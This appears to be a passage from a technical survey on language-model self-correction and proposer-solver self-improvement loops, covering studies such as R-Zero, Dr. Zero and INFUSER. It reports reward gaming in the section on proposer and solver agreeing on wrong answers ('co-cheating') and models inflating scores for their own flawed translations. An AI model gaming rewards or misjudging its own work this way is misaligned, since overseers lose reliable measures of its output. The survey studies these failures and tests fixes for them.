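Both Llama models corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one also changed almost a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, but still gained 25.5 points because it had few right answers to lose. The larger one changed only 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet lost a point.

The smaller model's first score is far below what models of its size usually reach on GSM8K, so much of its gain may come from a poor first attempt. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found this problem in an earlier study, which had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 on a task that asks for a text containing a long list of words. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first answer scored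 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

The effect of revision depends heavily on the type of task. A SAT problem asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Like the Sudoku grids in the generation-verification experiments, these values are hard to find and easy to check. Across five models, revision turned at most 2.1% of all SAT answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on the reasoning and expert-knowledge questions. Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy the subtasks of BBEH were to verify, and the subtasks rated easier tended to gain more from revision.

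In 2026 Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, stated the same threshold and tested it on seven models, using two mathematics benchmarks and one commonsense benchmark. Only o3-mini (up 3.4 points), Claude Opus 4.6 (up 0.6) and o4-mini (unchanged) avoided losing accuracy. GPT-5 was among the models that got worse. Liu and Meng report that a breaking rate below 0.5% separated the models that benefited from those that didn't. That can't be a general cutoff, because the distilled DeepSeek model in the table broke 4% of its right answers and gained 6.5 points. But the tolerable breaking rate is very small for a model that already gets most questions right.

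Stronger models may also be worse at correcting the errors they still make. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports, from small samples, that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own mistakes than stronger models did. The two Llama models didn't fit this pattern, but they were tested on different benchmarks.

The wording of the request changes how often a model breaks right answers and how often it repairs wrong ones. Zhang tried five instructions on BoolQ with 11 models, from "keep the answer unless the passage contradicts it" to strong encouragement to switch. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and the more forceful requests to switch added more broken answers than repairs. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) found a similar trade-off between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. But when Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify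 its answer first, its breaking rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2, though repairs barely increased. The original loss must have built up over several passes, because a single pass that breaks 2% of right answers can lower accuracy by at most two points.

### Higher scores for the same translation

In the worst case, the model's scores for its own work rise steadily while quality does not improve. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured this with translations into English from four less widely used languages. A model translated a sentence, listed the errors, scored the translation from −25 to 0, and revised it. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. They defined self-bias as the model's score minus the true score, averaged over the examples.

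One graduate student scored 50 of the Yoruba translations before the first revision and after the tenth. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student's scores did not measurably improve.

One sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first version reversed this, with "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Its second revision changed the phrasing to "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" but kept the mistake. The human score was −11 both times, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to 0, a perfect mark.

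The acceptance rule probably explains some of the growth in bias. Even a grader with random errors would produce it, because drafts the grader happens to overrate are more likely to replace the previous one than drafts it underrates. This effect adds to any preference the model has for its own output. Xu and colleagues found less bias with larger models and with accurate outside feedback.

Recent models still misjudge their own answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each of 86 AIME problems. At least one solution was correct for 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a correct one for only 41.9%. By the paper's measure, its choices recovered 36% of the possible gain from sampling, and Gemini-3.5-flash's recovered 43%. The experiment tested selection, not repeated revision, so it doesn't show whether newer models' self-bias still grows with each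 revision.

### When correct feedback doesn't help

If poor judgement were the only obstacle, accurate criticism from outside would remove it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. After each wrong attempt, the second model explained the error without revealing the answer, and the first model tried again, up to ten times. Right answers stayed as they were, so e was zero.

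With e = 0 and a constant repair rate, accuracy should climb towards 100%. Yang and colleagues saw this when they gave their models a perfect verifier, but in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. On AIME problems, even the best models stayed 15 to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the feedback correctly.

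Assuming the same repair rate for every error ignores that some errors are harder to repair than others. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers each have a 40% chance of being repaired on every attempt, and the other half are never repaired. The first attempt would repair 20% of the errors on average. If that rate continued, about 11% of the errors would remain after ten attempts, when in this example about 50% would.

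Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong at the end. Depending on the benchmark and version, o4-mini classified 62.8% to 100% of them as cases where Claude failed to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they sampled. This category may also include tasks the model couldn't do. On multiplication in an altered number system, no model exceeded 20% after ten attempts.

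Inability is a less convincing explanation for the results on multiple-choice questions. A model that is told it is wrong after each attempt can reach the right option by elimination, but the models often returned to the same one or two choices.

Jiang and colleagues found no consistent link between which errors persisted and the model's confidence in its first answer, the popularity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Errors also persisted on different questions for different models. Sampling more randomly on each attempt helped little. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already tried helped more, although accuracy still fell short of the target.

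The content of the feedback also mattered. On AIME, Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3% when the feedback included explanations, 26.7 points more than when the feedback only marked its answer wrong.

### Passes with outside information

Revising an answer with a check takes two steps, finding an error and fixing it. The repair rate c is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, multiplied by the share of those that the revision corrects. The breaking rate e is the share of right answers that the check flags, multiplied by the share of those that the revision breaks. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives these formulas for a system that looks up reference values.

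Suppose a model starts at 0.70 accuracy, the check flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and revision breaks 30% of the right answers it touches. If the check also supplies the correct reference value, the model might fix half of the flagged errors. The share of wrong answers corrected (c) is then 0.30, the share of right answers broken (e) is 0.03, and accuracy rises to 0.77. If the check only flags the answer, and the model fixes 5% of the flagged errors because it never knew the value, c falls to 0.03 and accuracy falls to 0.69. Better detection alone can't supply a missing fact, but it helps more with arithmetic slips, which the model can often fix once it knows where to look.

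User comments can help a model fix problems it misses on its own. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), seeing the user's comment raised the share of issues a large model resolved in naturalistic examples from 70% to 89%, and the share a small model resolved from 26% to 53%. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* had found no earlier study in which prompted self-criticism worked on general tasks, though it did find success with reliable outside feedback. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), however, reports significant gains both with and without outside resources, and steadier gains with them.

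Outside information can also raise the breaking rate. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a program that passed the real tests, including the hidden ones, but failed a generated test because the test's reference program was unreliable. A revision loop would then try to repair a correct program. One method that relied on generated tests stayed below its starting accuracy on every pass. Reitich found that showing a model extra material written by another model increased the number of working programs it broke from 28 to 100 out of 357.

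The ability of the model that wrote the solution also matters. Llama 3.2's accuracy on 500 arithmetic problems fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when Reitich gave it worked solutions from the weaker Mistral model. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it received Llama's solutions.

### When to stop

If a reliable check exists, the loop should stop as soon as an answer passes. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 scored 95.5% on 200 GSM8K problems, then 91.5% and 89.0% after one and two rounds of intrinsic self-correction. It reached 97.5% when the answer key decided when to stop. That result is little evidence of how well self-correction works without a key, but in practice test suites and proof checkers can also decide when to stop. If an answer still fails after about four attempts, more of the same feedback will probably help little. A developer can then rule out the answers already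 tried or pass the problem to a person.

Without an outside check, the sensible default is to keep the first answer. A developer who wants to revise anyway should run one revision pass on held-out problems and count how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right answers it breaks. This test takes more problems than a developer might expect. Reitich shows that GPT-4's drop from 191 right answers to 183 could include anywhere from zero to nine fixes, because the published totals don't show which answers changed. Even if they did, GPT-4's nine initial wrong answers would be too few to estimate how often revision fixes an error.

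The developer should also compare revision with other uses of the same compute. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 83.0% when copies of the model debated using nine responses, and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine responses.

Another option is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and correlation, selective revision left accuracy at 56.1%, although revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Training the classifier requires labelled examples. Zhang calls the results exploratory because the records don't show that every classifier was tested on separate data.

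For open-ended work, a developer can at least measure how often the model changes its answer. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. A model that rewrites nearly everything isn't distinguishing good drafts from bad ones. For an essay or a letter, the developer can keep the first draft and change it only where a person or a factual check has found a specific fault.

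## Letting the model set its own problems

The loops described so far trained models on existing problems, most of them written by people. When those run out, a developer can have the model write new ones. In proposer-solver training, one copy of a model writes the problems, another copy answers them, and the developer trains both. This removes the need for a problem set, but the model may write ambiguous or impossible problems, for which no label can be right. The earlier loops mostly avoided this kind of error, since a competition problem has a right answer even when the model's vote is wrong.

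### R-Zero and the reward for divided answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started both roles from the same model and gave the loop no outside problems or answers. One round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes mathematics problems, and the solver, whose weights stay fixed, answers each one ten times. The proposer trains with GRPO on a reward for dividing the solver's answers.
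2. The trained proposer writes 8,000 new problems. The solver answers each ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label.
3. A filter keeps the problems on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. The solver trains with GRPO on those problems, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

If p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

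r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for wording that resembles other problems in the same batch. The reward is 1 when half of the answers agree and 0 when they all do. The idea is that a problem the solver gets right half the time lies at the edge of its ability, where it has the most to learn. But p measures agreement, which can come out at one half for several reasons.

| Problem | Ten answers | p | Reward | Kept? | Label |
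|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 right | 1.0 | 0 | No | Right |
| Hard but clear | 5 right, 5 different wrong ones | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | Right |
| Hard, with a tempting mistake | 5 with the same mistake, 3 right, 2 others | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | Wrong |
| Ambiguous: "How many whole numbers lie between 1 and 10?" | 5 say 8, 5 say 10 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | Arbitrary |
| Very hard | 2 right, 8 different wrong ones | 0.2 | 0.4 | No | Right |
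| Shared misconception | 10 with the same mistake | 1.0 | 0 | No | Wrong |

An ambiguous problem earns as much reward as a hard, clear one. Better reasoning doesn't settle whether "between" includes both ends, so a problem that depends on this can keep earning reward after the solver has mastered the clear ones. Training on the label settles the question only by teaching the solver an arbitrary reading.

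The shared misconception earns the same reward as an easy problem. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) makes this criticism of any reward based on one solver's uncertainty. The filter at least keeps the wrong label out of training, but the model gets no chance to correct the misconception.

Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also serves as quality control, because very low agreement often means that a problem is ill-posed. This works when a faulty problem produces many different answers, but not when it has two sensible readings. Still, removing the filter lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's average after training from 49.1 to 47.4 on mathematics benchmarks and from 31.2 to 26.7 on general reasoning.

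### How accurate R-Zero's labels were

Huang and colleagues checked the labels by sampling 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The table also gives the accuracy of single answers from the solver that produced the votes, which had not yet been trained in that round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that were correct | 79% | 69% | 63% |
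| Single answers that were correct | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| Gain from voting, in points | 31 | 16 | 18 |

With 200 problems per round, the drop from 69% to 63% could be chance, but the drop from 79% to 63% is too large for that. The problems also got harder. The solver from the end of round 1 answered 59% of the first round's problems correctly and 47% of the third round's. The labels may be less accurate than the table shows, because GPT-4o answers even ambiguous problems, and a label that happens to match its answer counts as correct. In VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, Huang acknowledged that the labels' declining accuracy is a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

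The model's average mathematics score still rose from 42.6 to 48.1 in the first round and reached 49.1 after the third, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Training the same model on a standard set of labelled mathematics problems gave 49.0. So a loop with no outside answers briefly matched ordinary supervised training, even though more than a third of its newest labels were wrong. Most of the gain came in the first round, when the labels were most accurate. This would also be consistent with the model mostly sharpening skills it already had.

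Selvendran and Zhang tried to improve the reward by using three solvers, an R-Zero model at two levels of randomness and Llama-3.2-3B. The proposer earned a bonus of up to 0.5 when the solvers' most common answers differed. After one round, the average on three competition benchmarks was 1.34 points higher than R-Zero's, while GSM8K fell by 0.6. This is thin evidence for the new reward, because the comparison model had one round of R-Zero training and the new model had another round on top of that. Models can also disagree because a problem is ambiguous, so the bonus doesn't remove the original flaw.

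### Taking the answer from a program

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a loop in which the model proposes and solves programming tasks, and a program interpreter supplies the answers. In the simplest kind of task, the proposer writes a short program and an input, the interpreter runs it, and the solver predicts the output.

The postage program from the section on generated tests shows why this is safer. It was a wrong solution to the written task because it charged 4 euros for a 2.5 kg parcel instead of 5. But the question "What does this program return for 2.5?" still has exactly one correct answer, 4. There is no task description for the model to misread. The nearest thing to an ambiguous problem is a program whose output changes from run to run, and running it twice will usually reveal that.

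When the answers can be trusted, the proposer's reward can favor difficult tasks more strongly. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) set the reward to 1 − p, where p is the solver's real success rate, or to 0 if the solver never succeeds. A task solved once in ten attempts earns 0.9, compared with 0.2 under R-Zero's formula.

But correct answers didn't guarantee a better model. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 46.4 on mathematics after training with Absolute Zero, about three points lower than with R-Zero. Predicting what programs do is probably less useful practice for competition mathematics than solving mathematics problems, even badly labelled ones. An interpreter also can't guarantee that a problem is worth solving, even though it guarantees that the answer is right.

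### Different wording, same skill

A proposer can also earn its reward by repeatedly writing the same problem. R-Zero discourages this by penalizing similar wording among problems in the same batch, and removing the penalty lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that the penalty fell during training, suggesting greater variety, even though problems increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds and problems within a round increasingly required the same reasoning.

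Take a farmyard with 35 heads and 94 legs, where the solver has to find the number of chickens and rabbits. Then take a car park with 35 vehicles and 94 wheels, where it has to find the number of motorcycles and cars. The two share few words, but both come down to

x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94

so a solver that can do one can do the other.

Li and colleagues compare problems by their solutions instead of their wording. A separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turns each problem into a short program that solves it, with names such as "rabbits" replaced by neutral variables. Another model converts the program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists. The proposer loses reward when a new problem's program is too similar to others in the batch or to any from earlier rounds. The solver also practises on old problems, which make up about 30% of its training set.

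With these changes, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 52.6 on mathematics after five rounds, and the 8-billion-parameter version reached 56.5. R-Zero's best averages were 49.1 and 54.7, both after three rounds. At that point R-Diverse led by 1.6 and 0.7 points, so most of its final advantage came from continuing to improve in later rounds.

Replaying early problems may do more than add variety. These problems keep their old labels, which would be more accurate than newer ones if R-Diverse's labels deteriorate as R-Zero's did. The vote still supplies every label, and more varied problems don't make it more reliable.

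### Proposer and solver agreeing on wrong answers

Search agents look things up before answering, so their problems can come from documents instead. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a loop in which the proposer reads a document and writes a question with an answer, and the solver tries to answer the question by searching. The solver makes five attempts. If k of them match the proposer's answer, the proposer's reward is (5 − k)/4, except that it is 0 when none or all of them match. The highest reward is 1, when exactly one attempt matches.

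In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the two roles increasingly agreed on wrong answers. The reward is enough to explain this agreement, which they call co-cheating, and they stress that the term doesn't imply any intention to coordinate.

Suppose a document says that work on a bridge began in 1925 and that the bridge opened in 1932. The proposer asks when it opened and gives 1925 as the answer. The solver searches and finds 1932 every time, so the proposer gets no reward. But suppose another question with the same mistake gets into the training set. The solver learns to associate the bridge with 1925 and gives that year in one attempt out of five. The proposer now gets the maximum reward for the faulty question and learns to write more like it.

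To measure this, Chen and colleagues saved the document, the proposer's answer and the solver's five answers at each of 129 training steps. Once training had finished, GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, worked out a reference answer from each document and marked the saved answers against it. It judged about 86% of cases and left the rest unresolved because the document didn't support a verdict.

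They compared each solver answer with the proposer's answer and called the share of pairs that matched on the same wrong answer the false agreement. The opposite error is lost credit, the share in which the solver was right but the proposer's answer was wrong. The three quantities fit together exactly:

agreement = solver's accuracy + false agreement − lost credit

In the first round, false agreement was only 0.4% for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.3% for Qwen3.5-9B. Lost credit was larger, so the agreement measured in the loop understated the solver's accuracy. By the third round, false agreement had reached 6.1% and 8.8%. For the larger model, the solver's accuracy was 68.9%, but false agreement added 8.8 points and lost credit removed 2.5, so measured agreement was 75.2%. This overstated the solver's accuracy by more than six points, and about one match in nine was a shared mistake.

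### Voting on labels and cross-fitting

Chen and colleagues tested two fixes. The first checks the label before training. The same model answers each new question three times with the document and three times without it. If both sets have the same majority answer, that answer becomes the label. Otherwise the loop discards the question.

The other repair, cross-fitting, changes which solver scores the proposer. The researchers divided the documents into two groups and trained an extra solver on the questions from each. Each extra solver then scored new questions from the other group. In the example, the solver that scores the bridge question has never trained on a question about that document, so it has no special reason to answer 1925. The main solver still trains on questions from both groups.

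The table shows the third round for Qwen3.5-9B. The last column is the average on seven question-answering benchmarks, where the untrained model scored 40.9%.

| Loop | Labels correct | Solver correct | Agreement | False agreement | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 73.7% | 68.9% | 75.2% | 8.8% | 42.8% |
| With label voting | 77.0% | 72.7% | 78.8% | 7.2% | 43.6% |
| With cross-fitting | 85.1% | 71.2% | 70.9% | 3.7% | 51.2% |
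| With both | 87.8% | 75.4% | 73.2% | 1.7% | 51.5% |

Label voting removed 1.6 of the 8.8 points of false agreement for the larger model, and only 0.4 of 6.1 points for the smaller one. All six answers come from the model being trained, so they can share its mistakes. Cross-fitting cut false agreement by more than half at both sizes. It also brought agreement back to about the solver's true accuracy, which made agreement an informative signal for the loop again.

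A second solver isn't what made the difference. Chen and colleagues scored the same 3,000 saved questions with solvers that had trained on different material:

| Solver that scores the questions | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The main solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| A separate solver, trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| A solver trained on a random half of the questions | 5.0% | 6.2% |
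| A solver trained on the other documents | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Splitting the questions at random helped little because two questions from one document could land in different halves and contain the same mistake. Developers using this method have to divide the material by source. Documents copied from one another would presumably have to stay together too, and Chen and colleagues list overlapping sources as an open problem.

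The benchmark gain of more than eight points seems large for a repair that removed three to five points of false agreement. The proposer probably also wrote better questions once shared mistakes stopped earning reward, and the more accurate labels support this. A language model did all the marking, with no human check, and each version of the full loop appears to have had one run per model size. Cross-fitting added 72% to the reserved computing time for the smaller model, compared with 90% for label voting. Halving the extra solvers' training cut the increase to 36%, with nearly the same false agreement on the saved questions.

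Cross-fitting can't remove errors that both solvers learned in their original training. If the model had already learned, wrongly, that the bridge opened in 1925, dividing the documents would not correct the error.

### A few thousand human examples

One way to bring in outside information is to show the proposer examples of good problems. Yu and colleagues did this in R-Few, a modified version of R-Zero. Each time the proposer writes a problem, its prompt includes zero to five examples from a human-made set. The solver trains on medium-difficulty problems from both the proposer and the human-made set.

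The set held about 2,300 or 11,600 questions (1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000), so "minimal supervision" still means thousands of answered questions. The table shows the average over nine benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| All 232,000 examples, no proposer | 54.3 | 56.0 |

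The examples also kept R-Few's problems from degenerating. In R-Zero, a measure of variety based on distinct pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then recovered, but only because the problems became much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct pairs. Yu and colleagues think R-Zero's later problems were harder mainly because they were wordy. In R-Few, length and variety stayed stable while difficulty rose.

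The comparison leaves out a model trained on only the 2,300 or 11,600 examples, so it doesn't show how much the loop added. Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest the loop adds something. When they trained a model with R-Zero first and on labelled problems afterwards, it scored 2.35 points higher at 4 billion parameters, and 3.69 higher at 8 billion, than a model trained only on the labelled problems. This order also worked better than mixing the two kinds of data. A developer with a modest labelled set may do best to train on it last.

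### Problems drawn from documents

Documents are much easier to collect than answered questions. In SPICE (Yu et al., 2025), the proposer writes questions from a large collection of texts and takes the answers from the text. The proposer's reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, which gives the solver's results a variance of 0.25. Success means matching the document's answer, so a mistake the solver makes often does not become the label, as it can in R-Zero. SPICE scored 51.4 and 55.4 on the nine benchmarks above, ahead of R-Zero at both model sizes and about level with R-Few.

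But the solver can also fail half the time because a question is ambiguous, doesn't fit its document or comes with a wrong answer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSER*, raise this objection and reward the proposer for usefulness instead of difficulty. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly criticizes R-Zero's reward for measuring only how confused the solver is.

INFUSER's proposer writes questions and answers from 12,260 textbook passages on astronomy, biochemistry, geography and physics. The researchers also keep 800 science questions with known answers. In each round they calculate two things:

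- the direction in which the solver's weights would have to move to do better on the 800 questions
- the direction in which training on each new question would actually move them

The proposer's reward for a question is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is positive when training on the question should help with the 800 questions, near zero when the question is irrelevant, and negative when training on it should hurt performance on them. A question with a wrong answer will tend to score badly, even if it is the right difficulty. The solver never trains on the 800 questions, and the proposer never sees them.

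The next table gives the average on four general reasoning benchmarks. The researchers ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero themselves and took the R-Few and SPICE figures from those methods' own reports.

| Method | What comes from outside the model | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 29.5 | 34.4 |
| R-Zero | Nothing | 32.2 | 37.1 |
| Absolute Zero | A program interpreter | 32.9 | 37.6 |
| R-Few | 11,600 answered questions | 34.3 | 38.9 |
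| SPICE | Documents | 35.0 | 38.8 |
| INFUSER | Textbook passages, 800 answered questions | 35.4 | 40.6 |

The loops with more outside information did better, but the differences at the bottom of the table are small and the test conditions varied. The 800 questions also come from SuperGPQA, one of the four benchmarks. The researchers report little leakage, but a proposer that produces questions in one benchmark's style has an advantage on that benchmark. On MATH, the smaller INFUSER model scored 76.7, no better than R-Zero's 76.9.

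### Loops in which both roles kept improving

A solver has improved if it does better on outside benchmarks, but a proposer has improved only if its problems become harder while remaining clear and correctly labelled. The problems from R-Zero's proposer did not remain correctly labelled.

INFUSER has some of the best evidence that a model's questions can become both better posed and more challenging as it trains. Chen and colleagues found both changes across 100 short rounds, and the solver kept up with the questions. An 8-billion-parameter proposer that trained alongside the solver also led to better results in mathematics and coding than a fixed proposer with 32 billion parameters.

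The cross-fitted search agent also improved steadily. At the larger size, its benchmark average rose from 40.9% to 41.7%, 46.7% and then 51.2% over three rounds. The share of correct labels rose once cross-fitting began in the second round. The third round's gain of 4.5 points was only slightly smaller than the second round's 5.0. J-Zero, which also trains its judge, improved for ten rounds.

These loops relied on something outside the two roles, such as documents, answered questions or a judge already trained on preferences. The main exception is R-Diverse, which improved at mathematics for five rounds without outside answers. But the researchers measured only its benchmark scores, so its labels could have been getting worse, as R-Zero's did.

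Open-ended work is harder still. Huang and colleagues say that R-Zero depends on answers that are objectively right or wrong, and that it still can't handle creative writing or dialogue. Documents can be used to check the facts in such work, such as the deadline for a complaint, but not whether a letter is persuasive. A proposer rewarded for dividing the solver's opinions on persuasiveness would produce questions whose answers depend on taste.

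## Deciding how many rounds to run

Most published loops make their largest gains in the first round or two. Most also reach saturation, the point after which further rounds bring no measurable gain, within about six. A developer can't just copy the number of rounds from another study, because loops stop improving for different reasons. New problems can restart progress in a loop that has used up its old ones, but they do little for a loop whose labels are getting worse.

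### Where the gains ended

In an early comparison of round counts, *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on everyday knowledge, mathematics and programming, using known answers to separate correct outputs from wrong ones. Accuracy usually rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or declined. Meanwhile, the models' solutions became less varied and their performance fell on problems unlike those in training, losses that a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed.

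Later loops replaced the known answers with other filters. *MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a model to answer questions about pictures that other copies had designed and drawn with code, using majority votes as the labels. *RemoteZero* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find the part of an aerial photograph that suits a request, such as a site for resettling earthquake victims. An outside model judged its choices in the initial training, and a frozen copy of the previous round's model judged them in each later round.

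Gains can level off early even when a model gets outside help. *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained very small models on legal questions with corrected reasoning from a much stronger model, and most of the gain came in the first two of four rounds. The table also covers *Better, Faster* (2026), which tested STaR and ReST-EM on medical questions, and *ImProver 2* (2026), in which a model learns to rewrite formal proofs to be shorter or more modular.

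| Loop | Source of the verdict | Rounds run | Best round | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Known answers | At least 5 | Usually 4 or 5 | Level or slightly lower |
| *Better, Faster*, STaR and ReST-EM | Known answers | 5 | Before the last | Accuracy fell |
| *ImProver 2* | Checks on formal proofs | More than 3 | 2 or 3, depending on the measure | Level or lower |
| LegalDrill | Stronger model | 4 | Most of the gain by 2 | Marginal gains |
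| *Dr. Zero*, 3B | Proposer's answers | 3 | 3 | Little or no gain from further rounds |
| *Dr. Zero*, 7B | Proposer's answers | 3 | 2 | Fell from 0.372 to 0.360 |
| R-Zero, 4B | Majority vote | 4 | 3 | Fell from 49.1 to 46.5 |
| MM-Zero, 4B | Majority vote | 3 | 1 | Level or slightly lower |
| MM-Zero, 8B | Majority vote | 5 | 5 | Still rising slightly |
| RemoteZero | Previous round's model | 6 | 6 | Last round added 0.5 points |

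The length of a round varies between self-improvement loops. In MM-Zero, a round is only 20 training steps, so five rounds of one loop may involve less training than two rounds of another.

Several entries also depend on differences too small to trust. The larger MM-Zero model rose from 50.7% to 53.0% in the first round and reached 54.5% in the fifth. Li and colleagues also report 56.6% for the fifth round, but their ten benchmark scores average 54.5%. The last two rounds together added 0.4 points, which is also the difference between two measurements of the same untrained model. The larger Dr. Zero model's score fell in its third round, but more than half of the drop came from Bamboogle, a benchmark with only 125 questions.

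Running a loop much longer rarely produces a second rise in performance. *StudyBench* (2026) followed five loops that tried to turn textbook material into skill at Olympiad problems, using between 8 and 614 hours of GPU time. R-Zero and one other loop peaked and then declined, two went flat after an early rise, and one never improved. One of the loops that went flat, which changes only the text the model reads, made all its visible progress in the first 8.5 of its 62.5 hours.

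### Pass@K and rare solutions

One reason for saturation is that the loop has already brought out much of what the starting model could do. Pass@K helps to test this. It is the share of problems on which at least one of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 1% of success, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 8% for K = 8 and 47% for K = 64. A large K therefore reveals solutions that a model can write but rarely does.

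Suppose self-training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 10% to 40% and lowers it on another from 3% to 0.5%. Averaged over the two problems, the results are:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 20% |
| 8 | 39% | 51% |
| 64 | 93% | 64% |

The trained model does better with few attempts and worse with many. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found this crossover in a self-training loop where the model wrote short programs from examples of how they should change a piece of text, such as turning "Ada Lovelace" into "A. Lovelace". Strozzi created each task by running a random program on random names, dates, email addresses and codes. An interpreter could then check any proposed program exactly, without a stronger model.

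For each task, Strozzi gave Qwen3-4B two examples, and the model wrote eight programs. A program counted as a solution only if it also worked on examples withheld from the model. In each of two rounds, the model attempted new tasks, and Strozzi trained the next version on the programs that passed. Strozzi never trained the model on the random programs used to create the tasks.

The test had 200 easy tasks and 200 hard ones, some of which combined more operations than any task in the initial training. In the next table, "Before" means after the initial training but before the two rounds of self-training.

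| | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely program only | 25.5% | 38.0% | 22.5% | 33.0% |
| Pass@8 | 46.0% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Pass@64 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

On the easy tasks, the starting model's score rose 22 points from 8 to 64 attempts, while the trained model's rose only 8.5. Strozzi ran the training four times with different random seeds, and in every run the starting model was ahead at 64 attempts on both task sets, by 6 to 15 tasks out of 200.

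These results suggest that the loop made rare solutions more common without creating new ones. The checker can keep only programs that the model has written, so a solution the model never writes can't enter the training data. Making some programs more likely also makes others less likely, which would explain the loss at 64 attempts. The totals don't rule out a few new solutions, because a model can start solving some problems while it stops solving others. Finding those would require comparing the two models problem by problem.

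Gains also shrank in the second round. Averaged over the four runs, pass@8 on the easy tasks rose 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the hard tasks it rose 5.1 points and then 2.8. However, one run gained eight hard tasks in each round, and two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

The training data did not show that the model's range was narrowing, because the average number of different correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05. Developers should therefore measure variety in the model's answers to held-out problems, not in the solutions the filter keeps.

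Strozzi tested one small model on one kind of task, and other loops may behave differently. In *ImProver 2*, the trained models beat the untrained one at nearly every number of attempts. Strozzi also cites ProRL, a much longer reinforcement learning run whose researchers reported higher pass@K at every K and success on problems the starting model had never solved. Strozzi warns that a starting model's success rate can appear to be zero because the sample is small. On some types of task, the starting model failed all three to five attempts but succeeded 5% to 38% of the time when tested more widely.

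### Running out of problems

RemoteZero's accuracy on test images rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, with much smaller gains towards the end. When Yao and colleagues doubled the pool of requests at each stage, the gains remained substantial in the later stages. They conclude that the limited pool was the main cause of the plateau.

The experiment only partly supports this. The added requests came from the same dataset as the original ones, so the pool may have been growing towards its original size rather than beyond it. A more direct test would give new problems to the model that had stopped improving.

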